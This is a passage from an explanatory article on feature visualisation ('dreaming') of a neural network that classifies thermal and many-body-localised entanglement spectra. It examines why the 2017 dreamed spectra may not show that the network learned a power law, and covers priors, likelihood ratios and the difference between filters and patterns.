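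In one of their best examples of the method, the images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, and they suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without one. They also tried a looser target, in which the optimiser amplifies whatever a chosen layer already responds to in a photograph. The result then depends heavily on the starting photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

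Schindler and colleagues cite both traditions. They call the method "creation by refinement" and note that it had recently become popular as "dreaming". They could not draw on Olah and colleagues' survey of the practical problems with images, which was published seven months after their April 2017 preprint.

### What priors add

Without a prior, optimised images tend to be full of fine-grained noise that excites the network but resembles nothing in the training data. Olah and colleagues place the remedies on a scale that runs from unconstrained optimisation to searching a dataset for the examples with the highest response. Methods nearer the dataset end give more realistic results, but they make it harder to tell what causes the response from what only accompanies it in the data.

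**Norm penalties** keep the input from moving too far. In the linear case above, if we maximise z − (μ/2)|x − x_0|², where x_0 is the starting input and μ is the strength of the penalty, the optimum is x_0 + w/μ. The result no longer depends on the number of steps, but it does depend on μ, which we have to choose.

**Smoothness penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring entries. For images, a common choice is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, and both also suppress legitimate detail such as edges. Smoothness penalties would be risky for entanglement spectra. In an ordered list, the absolute differences add up to the last entry minus the first, so total variation would not constrain the shape in between. Penalising squared differences would be worse because, for fixed end points,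 their sum is smallest when all the steps are equal. This would favour a straight line against k, the signature of exponential decay, whatever the network had learned. A penalty on curvature against ln k would likewise favour a power law.

**Random transformations** rest on the idea that a real feature should survive small changes to the input. Before each gradient step, Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They found that even small transformations suppress noise effectively. Shifting has no obvious counterpart for an entanglement spectrum, because an entry's position is its rank. Adding random noise about as large as the differences between disorder realisations might have the same effect.

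**Generative models** are the strongest priors. One method trains a second network to turn a short code into realistic examples, then optimises the code instead of the example. Another learns how probable an input is and raises that probability together with the target. Olah and colleagues say these methods give the most photorealistic pictures, but warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the prior. This would make them unusable for the question about power laws, because a generator trained on localised spectra would produce power laws even for a classifier that had only learned to use λ_1.

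**Physical constraints** rule out inputs that no real system could produce. One can correct the input after each step, for example by sorting the entries and setting negative ones to zero. One can also optimise variables for which the constraints hold automatically, such as the logarithms of the gaps between successive entries. Schindler and colleagues required the eigenvalues to be nonnegative and in ascending order. Even these mild constraints shape the result, because an ordered spectrum always rises, so the rise is not evidence of anything the network learned.

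The choice of variables also affects the path the optimisation takes, but not the function being maximised. For images, Olah and colleagues optimised the strengths of spatial waves instead of pixel values, scaled so that all frequencies carried equal energy, for 2,560 steps. Zhu and Cangelosi also used waves, with 1,000 steps. This change of variables improves the pictures a great deal, but Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima.

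Each entry x_k of the spectrum is −ln λ_k, so taking a gradient step on the eigenvalues instead of the entries multiplies the change in x_k by 1/λ_k². In the localised example with κ = 0.7, the eighth entry would move about 20 million times as far relative to the first as it does with a step on the entries. The dreamed spectrum could therefore look entirely different, even with the same network and target.

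### Use in current interpretability research

The main alternative to activation maximisation is now searching a dataset for inputs that excite a unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that testing every neuron on a large collection of images takes a lot of computation, and that the collection may not contain the most informative image. It also warns that unconstrained optimisation can produce inputs that excite a unit but don't resemble natural images, and proposes another method to avoid this.

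Much recent work optimises inputs to excite the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a larger model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, which single neurons often do not. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layers of an image classifier and maximised a feature that was active mainly for golf balls. The image started as random noise, then developed circular shapes and later the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

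Flovik also mapped which parts of real photographs activate each feature, and changed the classifier's weights to suppress chosen features. When he suppressed the feature for churches, the classifier's accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on other classes. This result is evidence about what the network uses, and it does not depend on anyone recognising an object in a synthetic image.

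Language models pose a different difficulty because words cannot change by small amounts. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, use the gradient only to suggest which tokens (the pieces into which the model splits text) to swap, then test the candidates by running the model. Their targets are sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompts are ten tokens long, and a fluency penalty that grows during the run discourages text to which the model assigns low probability. This penalty serves the same purpose as smoothness does for images. Cardoso et al. report better results than earlier methods across layers and types of feature. They also found that a run's success depended strongly on the starting prompt, so their method first builds several groups of promising prompts and improves each group separately.

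The closest parallel to the localisation classifier is work on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept, such as "horse", in the internal activity of a larger network. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts and got an average accuracy of 81%. They then trained a second set with no examples of the concept, using the first probes' false positives as the positive examples. These probes still reached 74%, presumably because they had picked up things that tend to accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore use feature visualisation, among other techniques, to examine what a probe has learned. They note that researchers rarely do this for probes trained on labelled examples, and suspect that the reason is confirmation bias, since someone who has chosen the concept in advance easily assumes that the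 probe has captured it.

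## What did the 2017 experiment do and find?

Schindler and colleagues also chose their two classes in advance and used dreaming to check what their network had learned about them. The details of the training data affect what a dreamed spectrum can show.

### The training data

The researchers used exact diagonalisation to compute every eigenstate of chains of 12 to 18 spins with equal numbers of up and down spins. An 18-spin chain has 48,620 such eigenstates per disorder realisation. They dropped the lowest and highest 10% in energy, since states near the edges deviate from the general trend of their regime. They labelled the rest ETH at h̄ = 0.25 and MBL at h̄ = 12.

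The paper assumes that almost all eigenstates at each of these two disorder strengths belong to the regime they are labelled with, and does not check them individually. The weak field could not be zero because the chain without a field is integrable, and integrable chains need not thermalise in the usual sense.

The network receives only part of each entanglement spectrum. Of the separate lists that make up the full spectrum, one for each total z-spin of part A, Schindler and colleagues kept only the longest. If we cut the 18-site chain in the middle, this list has 126 of the 512 values. They then kept the lower half of the list, which corresponds to the larger density-matrix eigenvalues. That leaves 63 numbers, or just under six doublings of the rank k. (An appendix gives 126 as the largest input size, which is the length before halving.)

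They report discarding half of the eigenvalues because these were all below 10^(−16), where rounding errors dominate. This is plausible for localised states but hard to reconcile with the random-state model of thermal states, in which even the smallest of the 126 eigenvalues is typically around 10^(−7). Discarding half probably made little difference to the classification, since keeping one third or two thirds of the eigenvalues gave the same phase diagram.

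The paper does not discuss that, for strongly localised eigenstates, keeping a single list often leaves the largest eigenvalue out of the input. Such an eigenstate is close to one fixed arrangement of spins, so nearly all its weight lies in the list that matches the arrangement's number of up spins in part A. The network receives that list for only about a third of the arrangements of 18 spins.

In a random 18-site state, the 63 entries run from about 4.6 to 6.4, while a localised spectrum from the matching list starts near 0. But if the main arrangement has one up spin too many in part A, the first entry comes from a small admixture in which that spin has crossed the cut. For a field difference of 8, the two-spin formula gives λ ≈ 0.004 for this admixture, or an entry of about 5.6, which is within the thermal range. A threshold on λ_1 would work on full spectra but may therefore fail on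 this data. The entries after the first should still rise far more steeply than in a thermal spectrum, so relative features such as steepness are more reliable for a network trained on these lists.

### The network and its cost function

The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. With 63 inputs and two outputs, that makes about 68,000 adjustable weights and biases, enough to memorise many peculiarities of the training data. Schindler and colleagues took three precautions against this:

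- **Dropout:** each training step uses a random half of the hidden units, so that no unit can rely on a particular partner.
- **Weight decay:** a penalty on the hidden-layer weights V shrinks those that do not help to lower the error.
- **Cross-validation:** they split the labelled spectra at random into equal training and test sets, repeated the training many times, and averaged the outputs of the resulting networks.

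The weights started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training took 3,000 to 4,000 steps of size 10^(−4), each on a batch of 100 labelled spectra and 100 unlabelled ones. The cost function has three terms:

Cost = −Σ_labelled ln p_correct − δ Σ_unlabelled [p_ETH ln p_ETH + p_MBL ln p_MBL] + μ|V|²

Here p_correct is the confidence in the right label, and |V|² is the sum of the squared hidden-layer weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy and the last is the weight decay. The main results use δ = μ = 1, and the paper reports that the exact values matter little if they are of order 1.

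The middle term is the confidence optimisation. The unlabelled spectra come from disorder strengths between 0.25 and 12, and each adds the entropy of the network's output to the cost. This entropy is largest when the network is undecided and falls to zero when it is certain of either class. To see what the term does in training, we can differentiate it with respect to the logit difference z. Gradient descent then pushes z by an amount proportional to

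z · p_MBL · (1 − p_MBL)

| Confidence in MBL | z | Entropy cost | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The push has the same sign as z, so it strengthens whichever answer the network already rates as more likely, and it is zero for a spectrum at exactly 50%. But the network uses the same weights for every spectrum, so training can satisfy the term only by placing the decision boundary where few spectra lie and making the logits steep there.

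This term is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the phase diagram, but for the same reason it cannot ensure that the boundary is in the right place. A network that confidently classified every intermediate spectrum as localised would make the term almost zero, and could still classify the labelled examples perfectly. The argument for the term is that it brought the boundary into line with the gap ratio r, as described above.

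The weight decay is weaker than suggested by Neupert's 2019 talk, *Applications of Neural Networks in Condensed Matter Physics*, which described it as favouring a network with only a few nonzero weights. With μ = 1 and a step size of 10^(−4), plain gradient descent shrinks a weight that receives no other gradient by 0.02% per step, so after 3,000 steps the weight still has 55% of its random initial value. These remaining values do not reduce the test accuracy, but they affect the gradient used to generate a dream, and they differ from one trained network to the next.

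### How well it classifies

The network classified new labelled spectra with perfect accuracy for every chain length, and also when the training and test spectra came from different disorder realisations. The second result rules out the possibility that the network had only memorised one set of fields.

Schindler and colleagues applied the network to 16-site chains at intermediate disorder and averaged its confidence over 40 disorder realisations to draw a phase diagram. Extracting a single critical disorder strength from the diagram requires two thresholds, one for how confident the network must be to count a spectrum as localised and one for the share of spectra that must count as localised. With both at 90%, the first preprint gives a critical value of about 3.6 ± 0.5. The revised version gives about 2.8 ± 0.5.

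The first figure is close to the 3.7 from early scaling analyses, and the preprint notes the agreement with the literature. That agreement is weak support because the 3.7 estimate is itself in doubt. The lower figure doesn't show that the method failed, since the boundary depends on chain length. Schindler and colleagues call their method "uncontrolled" and do not recommend it for determining a precise critical value.

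To study single disorder realisations, they drew one set of random fields and multiplied them all by an increasing factor. They then compared two maps of an 18-site chain, one showing how much the entanglement entropy varied among 512 successive eigenstates, and the other showing the fraction of those eigenstates to which the network gave a confidence between 10% and 90%. Both maps put the transition region in the same place, but the network's map was sharper. The sharper boundary is not necessarily more accurate, because the confidence optimisation penalises uncertain outputs.

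The position of the boundary varied considerably between realisations. Much of this variation arises because the average size of the sixteen random fields differs between realisations, typically by about 14%. The paper reports a correlation of 0.76 between this average and the inverse of the critical disorder strength, so a realisation with weak fields needs a higher disorder strength to localise.

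Schindler and colleagues also classified individual eigenstates at several places along the chain. They took 10,000 eigenstates of an 18-site chain and cut each at seven positions, with 6 to 12 spins in part A. The length of the spectrum depends on the cut, so they trained a new network for each position. At strong disorder, the few states that looked thermal at one cut hardly ever looked thermal at all seven. At weak disorder, a substantial fraction of the states that looked localised at one cut looked localised at all of them.

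This asymmetry fits the idea that small thermal "bubbles" survive inside localised states. The first preprint's abstract presented it as numerical confirmation of renormalisation-group predictions, but the published abstract claims only that the network can map the structure of eigenstates with spatial resolution. The published claim is safer because the seven cuts span only a third of a short chain.

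Retraining the same network did not always give the same classifications. For one 18-site realisation, the researchers trained 50 networks that differed in their random initial weights and random choice of training data, and compared them in pairs. On average, one network in a pair confidently classified 0.8% of the eigenstates as thermal while the other confidently classified them as localised, or the reverse. For another 7%, only one of the two networks gave a confident classification. The paper attributes the differences mainly to the initial weights and describes them as negligible on average.

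The disagreements matter more for dreaming. Both averages include disorder strengths at which almost every eigenstate is easy to classify, but the disagreements are most frequent in the transition region, enough that the paper suggests using their peak to locate the transition. All the dreams start from spectra in that region.

### Dreaming, step by step

Schindler and colleagues said they used the dreaming test to gain insight into how the network operates and to rule out pathological behaviour. They started from real spectra for which the network's confidence in each class was between 40% and 60%, so the logit difference was at most about 0.41 in either direction. Lewis, by contrast, started his melodies from random numbers.

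The advantage of this choice is that an undecided spectrum lies on the network's decision boundary, so the gradient there shows which changes tip the decision. The cross-entropy gradient is also about half its maximum size, so runs do not stall at the start. The disadvantage is that the starting spectra already have much of the structure of real ones. In the transition region, the largest eigenvalues fall faster than in a random state, which is part of what one hopes to see in a dream towards MBL.

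They optimised these spectra towards either ETH or MBL by lowering the cross-entropy between the network's output and the desired label. Each run took 200,000 steps of size 10^(−4).

To keep the result a possible spectrum, Schindler and colleagues required the eigenvalues of the reduced density matrix to be nonnegative and to run from smallest to largest. The paper's wording is slightly puzzling, since the network's input is −ln λ_k, and any real value of −ln λ_k gives a positive λ_k. The first constraint has an effect only if it applies to the entries −ln λ_k themselves, where it means that no eigenvalue may exceed 1. On that reading, the second constraint keeps the entries in their usual ascending order. Schindler and colleagues consider both constraints necessary because the network cannot be expected to have learned either of them. Every labelled example satisfied both, so they did not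 help distinguish the classes.

The optimisation did not require the eigenvalues to add up to 1. The training spectra did not add up to 1 either, because each was half of one list chosen from several. Even a whole list would have fallen short, since the longest list in a random 18-site state has only about a third of the total weight. Requiring a sum of 1 would therefore have made the dreamed spectra less like the training data. But without that requirement, the optimiser could move a whole spectrum up or down, and no later step corrected for that.

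Finally, they averaged the dreams over 40 separately trained networks, so that the result would not reflect the quirks of any single one. If the leftover random weights contribute independently in each network, averaging reduces their effect by a factor of about six. It does not remove anything the networks share, such as a shortcut that is easy to learn from the training data. The average also does not show how much the individual dreams differed, which would have been useful to know given how often the networks disagreed in the transition region.

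### Real and dreamed spectra

The results are in a two-panel figure whose horizontal axis is the eigenvalue index. According to the revised text, the plot is logarithmic. The first panel shows 140 real spectra from a single disorder realisation of the 18-site chain, cut in the middle. Thermal spectra are blue, localised ones red, and undecided ones black. The network is fully confident about every blue and red spectrum.

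The second panel shows the dreams that started from 20 of the black spectra. They separate into two groups whose shapes resemble the real thermal and localised spectra, but the two panels have different scales.

Schindler and colleagues infer from the resemblance that the network has learned the "relative characteristic shapes" of the two kinds of spectrum. They take the difference in scale as a sign that it is not sensitive to absolute magnitudes, and attribute this to the network only having to tell the two classes apart, not describe each on its own. In slides, Neupert summarises the result as "Shape reproduced, magnitude not".

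The explanation is reasonable, and the choice of a single list supports it, because the overall height of a localised spectrum varies so much between eigenstates. But the scale of a dreamed spectrum also depends on the optimiser. Cross-entropy descent moves the input only a short way when the logits are steep, and the confidence optimisation makes them steep where dreaming starts. The input may therefore stop far from any real localised spectrum even if the network responds to absolute magnitudes. A more direct test would be to halve every entry of a real localised spectrum and see whether the network's confidence changes.

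The published version, from June 2017, claims more than the relative shapes. Its abstract states that the network "correctly learns by itself the power-law structure" of localised spectra. The first preprint, from April, describes the same dreaming procedure but claims only the relative shapes. It does not mention a power law or cite Serbyn and colleagues, who had derived the power law the year before. Neupert cited them on the slide with the dreamed spectra.

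The comparison with the power law seems to have been made after the dreamed spectra were produced, to interpret them. That is legitimate, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. The timing matters more because the comparison appears to rest on visual resemblance. Schindler and colleagues report neither an exponent for the dreamed spectra nor a fit that compares a power law with other steeply rising curves.

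The difference in scale also limits the power-law claim, because stretching or compressing a spectrum changes its exponent γ, although shifting the whole spectrum up or down does not. If a dreamed spectrum is a straight line against ln k but rises only a tenth as far as a real one, its exponent is ten times too small. So even if the dreams follow a power law, they may have the wrong γ, which is the physically important quantity because it depends on the localisation length.

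In *Machine learning out-of-equilibrium phases of matter*, Venderley, Khemani and Kim (2017) cite this experiment among the efforts to extract information from entanglement spectra with neural networks, but say it was unclear whether machine learning had so far offered any new insights. Physicists already knew about the power law, so it does not count as a new insight.

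## Why is the input a classifier scores highest not a typical member of its class?

The dreamed spectra of 2017 had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale. Better training would not necessarily have fixed this, because even a perfect classifier can give its highest scores to inputs that rarely occur in the class. The network is trained to tell two classes apart, and the input that is easiest to distinguish from one class is usually not a typical example of the other.

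### What a perfect classifier computes

Call the two classes A and B (unrelated to the parts A and B of the chain). Suppose a particular input x occurs n_A times in the training data with label A and n_B times with label B. If the network gives it a confidence p in B, these examples add

−n_B ln p − n_A ln(1 − p)

to the cross-entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = n_B/(n_A + n_B). If the classes are equally common and there is plenty of data, the counts are proportional to the probabilities of x in each class, so

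p_B(x) = P(x|B) / (P(x|A) + P(x|B)),  z(x) = ln [P(x|B) / P(x|A)]

In *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, Arnold and Schäfer (2022) derive this result for networks that classify phases of matter and show that squared error leads to the same formula. If B were more common than A, z would gain a constant but its gradient would stay the same.

Dreaming towards B therefore maximises a likelihood ratio. The density P(x|B) can be as small as you like, provided P(x|A) is much smaller still.

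If a single feature x is normally distributed with unit variance in both classes, with mean 0 in A and mean 2 in B, the logit difference is z = 2x − 2, which increases without bound as x increases.

| x | Density in A | Density in B | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.054 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 8 × 10^(−23) | 5 × 10^(−15) | 0.99999998 |

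The most probable member of B, at x = 2, gets a confidence of only 0.88. The input x = 10 gets a confidence of nearly 1, although it would almost never occur in either class. The classifier is still working correctly, because if x = 10 did come from one of the two classes, B would be the right answer.

The ratio can also have a maximum at a finite x. If we double the standard deviation of class A to 2, the confidence in B peaks at 0.80 at x = 2.67, still on the far side of B's mean. Beyond that point the confidence in A rises with x, because the broader distribution has the heavier tail. Dreaming towards A from x = 4 therefore moves the input to the right, away from A's mean, until the classifier is almost certain of A. Localised spectra vary much more between eigenstates than thermal ones do, so dreams towards MBL may move further from typical members of their class than dreams towards ETH.

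### Phase classifiers with a known ideal output

For some physical systems the probabilities are known, which lets one work out the ideal classifier without training a network. The simplest case in Arnold and Schäfer's paper is the Ising model, a square grid of spins that point up or down and have lower energy when neighbours agree. At low temperature nearly all the spins align, and at high temperature they are close to random. In thermal equilibrium a configuration with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. For a classifier trained on one cold and one hot temperature, this gives

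ln (P_hot / P_cold) = (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot) E + constant

The ideal classifier therefore uses only the energy. Physicists usually distinguish the two phases by the magnetisation, the average direction of the spins, but this classifier gives the same output for any two configurations with the same energy, whatever their magnetisation.

Arnold and Schäfer did not optimise inputs, but their formula determines what a dream would produce. The "cold" score is highest for the fully aligned grid, which is what very cold samples look like. The "hot" score is highest for the configuration with the most energy, a checkerboard in which every spin opposes all four of its neighbours, whereas real hot samples are disordered. Anyone who took the checkerboard as typical of the hot phase would wrongly conclude that heating creates alternating order.

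The same paper also shows that an ideal classifier trained on data from the two ends of the temperature range puts the transition at the wrong temperature. Its average output follows the probability of finding the aligned ground state, which changes fastest at a temperature that drifts towards zero as the grid grows, while the true transition stays at about 2.27 in units of the coupling. Earlier work had found the right temperature with small, strongly regularised networks, and Arnold and Schäfer reproduce this by limiting their networks' capacity. When they lift the limits, the networks get better at classifying, but their estimate of the transition temperature moves to the ideal classifier's wrong value. Arnold and Schäfer conclude that the networks that found the right temperature underfit the data, and that ideal classifiers measure changes in probability distributions without being explicitly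 based on order parameters.

They also tested localisation in a chain of eight sites with eight bosons and an irregular potential. The ideal classifier worked here, as its output changed fastest within the range of disorder strengths where earlier studies place the boundary. At that boundary, the chance of finding the particles back in their starting arrangement rises sharply. But the inputs were measured arrangements of particles, so we can't infer from this result what a network learns from entanglement spectra.

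The formula for the ideal output also holds only for inputs that occur in the training data. For any other input, minimising the loss function leaves the output free to be anything between 0 and 1, and Arnold and Schäfer call the physical relevance of the network's output there questionable. Such inputs rarely turn up when classifying real samples, which limits the harm. The problem is much more serious for dreaming, because the optimiser moves to an input however improbable it is.

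Entanglement spectra are lists of real numbers, so practically no spectrum occurs twice, and the two labelled classes do not overlap. The ideal confidence is therefore 1 for every localised training spectrum, typical or not. Which of them gets the highest logit depends on the network's architecture, the weight decay and the length of training. Between training examples, a network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, which creates the gradient that a dream follows. At best, the network's score follows the likelihood ratio, but a real network can depart from it in ways that depend on the training.

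Neupert and colleagues trained a deep network to tell healthy leaves from unhealthy ones, with a test accuracy of about 95%. Dreams that started from random noise reached high confidence but still looked like noise. They attribute this to extrapolation, which is surely part of the cause. But even with a network that extrapolated perfectly, dreaming would still maximise the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, which doesn't require the image to look like a leaf.

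### Filters and patterns

With more than one feature, a dream can also change features that do not differ between the classes at all. Suppose two features each have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The class means are (0, 0) for A and (1, 0) for B, so only the first feature differs. For normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix Σ, the logit difference is linear, with weights

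w = Σ^(−1) (m_B − m_A) = (1/0.19) · (1, −0.9) ≈ (5.3, −4.7)

The second feature gets a large negative weight because it measures the noise in the first. If both features are high, the first is probably high by chance. Subtracting the second removes most of that noise and raises the accuracy from 69% with the first feature alone to 87%.

A dream towards B moves along w, so it lowers the second feature almost as fast as it raises the first. From the midpoint (0.5, 0), it reaches a confidence of 0.99 at about (0.98, −0.43), where the saturation of the cross-entropy would nearly stop it. Raising the logit difference to 20 instead moves the input to (2.6, −1.9), which is 7.8 standard deviations from the mean of B after accounting for the correlation. Both dreams wrongly suggest that members of B have a low second feature.

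Researchers encountered this problem when they interpreted the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. In one of their examples, the first channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), so the channel with no brain signal gets a weight of the same size as the other. In another example, the channel that carries no information about the class gets twice the weight of the one that does. They point out that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

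The gradient of a linear classifier is its filter. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use a two-dimensional example to show that a filter may reveal little about the signal. The filter has to rotate with the noise to keep cancelling it, but when the signal changes direction, the filter changes only in length or sign. They also found the problem in VGG16, a deep image network, where a direction learned from the data captured more of the information behind each neuron's output than the neuron's weight vector did.

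For a linear classifier there is a simple way back from the filter to the pattern:

a = Σ_x w / Var(w · x)

Here Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the data, and the denominator only sets the scale. In the example, multiplying the within-class covariance by w gives 5.26 − 0.9 × 4.74 = 1 for the first feature and 0.9 × 5.26 − 4.74 = 0 for the second, which removes the spurious feature. Using the covariance of both classes together gives a longer vector in the same direction.

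For the ideal linear classifier, the pattern is the difference between the class means, which can be computed without any classifier. The pattern is informative about a particular network because Σ_x w is the covariance of each feature with that network's own score. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) emphasises this point. Using the true labels instead of the score would explain the task, not the model.

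The correction can make a feature look important when the network doesn't use it. Suppose a cruder network uses only the first feature, with weights (1, 0). Its pattern is (1, 0.9), so the second feature looks nearly as important as the first although the network ignores it. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) raises this objection to the method: the covariance step can spread the importance of one highly informative feature over all the others. A claim about what a network has learned therefore needs both the filter, which shows what changes the network's output, and the pattern, which shows what accompanies that output in real data.

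Gjølbye and colleagues extend the correction to nonlinear classifiers. Their example has two independent signals, s_1 and s_2, and a label that depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The features are s_1 + d, s_2 − d and d, where d is noise unrelated to the label. A classifier can recover the signals by combining the features, then use their product s_1 s_2 as its score, and the sign of this score always gives the correct label. The derivative of the score with respect to the third feature is s_1 − s_2, which is rarely zero, so dreaming would change that feature even though it is pure noise. To correct this, they approximate the classifier by a linear function near one input, then compute the pattern from real data in that neighbourhood. In the example, this gives the third feature a weight of zero. But the method needs enough real examples near the input, so it can't be used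 on a dreamed input that is far from all the data.

### What a density prior changes

If P(x) is the density of the data as a whole, Bayes' rule gives

ln P(B|x) + ln P(x) = ln P(x|B) + ln P(B)

The last term is a constant, so when ln P(x) is added to the logarithm of an ideal classifier's confidence, the maximisation depends on the density of the class instead of the likelihood ratio. The optimum is then the most probable member of B rather than the input that best distinguishes B from A. It moves from infinity to x = 2 in the one-feature example, and to (1, 0) in the two-feature example.

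The exact result depends on adding the two logarithms with equal weight. Adding ln P(x) to the logit difference instead puts the optimum in the one-feature example at about x = 4, two standard deviations beyond the mean of B. Halving the weight of the prior moves it to about x = 6. Image researchers usually raise logits and adjust the prior until the pictures look good, so their optima need not be the most probable members of any class.

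Part of a dream can come from the prior rather than the classifier. In the two-feature example, a cruder classifier might use the first feature as well as possible and ignore the second. With the same prior, the ideal classifier's dream ends at (1, 0) and the cruder one's at about (1.25, 0.29). The value of 0.29 comes entirely from the prior, which raises the second feature because it usually rises with the first. If we saw only this dream, we could easily conclude that the classifier had learned the correlation between the two features.

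A good control is to repeat the optimisation with the same prior and a deliberately limited classifier, because features that appear in both dreams are not evidence of what the better network has learned.

A probability density also depends on the variables used to describe the data, whereas the likelihood ratio does not. Suppose one entry −ln λ of a spectrum is normally distributed around 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The most probable entry is 6. If we use the eigenvalue λ instead, the most probable eigenvalue corresponds to an entry of 10, because the change of variables stretches some regions and compresses others. "The most probable localised spectrum" therefore has no meaning until we choose between the two descriptions.

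Even then, the most probable input is not typical when there are many features. The longest spectra in the 2017 experiment have 63 values, and a draw from a normal distribution in 63 dimensions usually lies about √63 ≈ 7.9 standard deviations from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but draws almost never land near it because so little of the space is there. A dream with a perfect density prior would therefore be smoother than almost any real spectrum. To see typical members of a class, one has to draw samples from P(x|B) instead of maximising it.

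### When a dream does show class structure

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the filter w points the same way as the pattern, which is the difference between the class means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states that the two directions coincide only in this case. That is right if they must coincide for every possible difference between the means. For one particular difference, they also coincide if it lies along a principal axis of the noise, because multiplying by Σ^(−1) then changes only its length.

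In an Ising grid whose edges wrap around, all sites are equivalent by symmetry, so the direction that raises every spin equally is a principal axis of the covariance matrix. Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, examined a network with four hidden units that classified such grids with 98% accuracy. The input to each hidden unit was almost exactly a linear function of the magnetisation, but the weights looked like noise with a slight tendency towards one sign. A dream for one of these units would have looked much the same. The connection with magnetisation became visible when they plotted the units' responses to real configurations, which is closer to computing a pattern than to dreaming.

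They then added cold configurations in which large domains of opposite spin split the grid into bands. The weights of a network with 16 hidden units now showed clear crossed stripes that matched the usual orientation of the domains. Since the gradient for a hidden unit is its row of weights, dreaming would have revealed these stripes directly.

Entanglement spectra have no symmetry of this kind, because each entry has its own rank. The entries of a localised spectrum also tend to shift up or down together, and a good filter cancels this shared noise by raising some entries and lowering others. So an entry that falls in a dream towards MBL need not be lower in real localised spectra. To check, one could take the classifier's gradient at a spectrum it scores about equally for both phases, and multiply it by the covariance matrix of real spectra from the transition region. The product gives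 a pattern value for each entry. If an entry changes in the dream but its pattern value is near zero, the classifier is probably using it to cancel noise.

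## Did the network learn the power law?

A network has learned the power law in a weak sense if making a spectrum more like a power law raises its MBL score, and in a stronger sense if the network also scores a power law higher than other curves that rise just as far. The abstract of the 2017 paper suggests the stronger sense, but dreaming only changes a spectrum in whatever direction raises its score, so it can at best support the weaker one. A network that has learned the power law only in the weak sense may also classify an exponentially decaying spectrum as localised.

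### The evidence in the dreamed spectra

Schindler and colleagues started every dream from a spectrum that the network could not classify confidently, and the two targets still led to clearly different shapes. The starting spectra therefore cannot explain the whole result. Something in the trained weights pushed the inputs towards the shapes of real thermal and localised spectra. Neupert's leaf classifier, by contrast, reached high confidence with inputs that still looked like noise. Averaging over 40 networks also makes it unlikely that the shapes come from any one network's random initial weights.

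The result agrees with a law that Serbyn and colleagues had derived without a neural network, but this agreement is weaker evidence that the network learned the law than it seems. If the localised training spectra follow a power law on average, any network whose gradient points towards the average localised spectrum will dream something like a power law, even if it cannot distinguish a power law from other steep curves.

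The figure caption bases the power-law claim on the nearly linear slope of the localised dreams in a logarithmic plot. A straight line indicates a power law only if the axis for the index k is also logarithmic, and the caption does not specify that axis's scale.

Even on the right axes, a nearly straight line is weak evidence of a power law. Over the 63 ranks of the network's input, an exact exponential has a correlation of 0.90 with ln k. Sorting 63 uniformly distributed random numbers gives about the same correlation, so the ordering constraint could produce a fairly high value by itself. The starting spectra can raise it further. For example, a starting spectrum with x_k = 2 ln k rises by 8.3 over the 63 ranks. If the dream adds 4 to that rise in equal steps from rank to rank, about a third of the final rise is exponential, but the correlation with ln k is still 0.985. Ruling out such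 cases would require fitting rival curves to the dreams and comparing the errors, which the paper does not do.

### A steepness detector that dreams a power law

The following argument shows that dreaming can produce a perfect power law from a very simple classifier that cannot recognise one. The argument does not come from Schindler and colleagues or from the later studies.

Suppose the classifier is linear, with weights proportional to the difference between the average localised spectrum and the average thermal one. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy produces exactly these weights in its first step if they start at zero and the classes are equally common, and strong weight decay keeps them close to that direction. The average thermal spectrum is nearly flat and the average localised one rises as γ ln k, so the weights are roughly ln k plus a constant. If we choose the constant so that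 the overall height of a spectrum has no effect, we get

z = s Σ_k w_k x_k + b,  w_k = ln k − (average of ln k over all ranks)

where s and b are constants. Each step of a dream towards MBL adds a multiple of w to the spectrum, which is a straight line against ln k. After enough steps, the result is close to a power law from any starting point.

The table gives the sum Σ w_k x_k for four spectra with eight entries.

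| Shape | x_1, x_2, x_4, x_8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0, 3.3, 6.7, 10 | 16.7 |
| Exponential | 0, 1.4, 4.3, 10 | 16.5 |
| Rising as (k − 1)² | 0, 0.2, 1.8, 10 | 15.2 |
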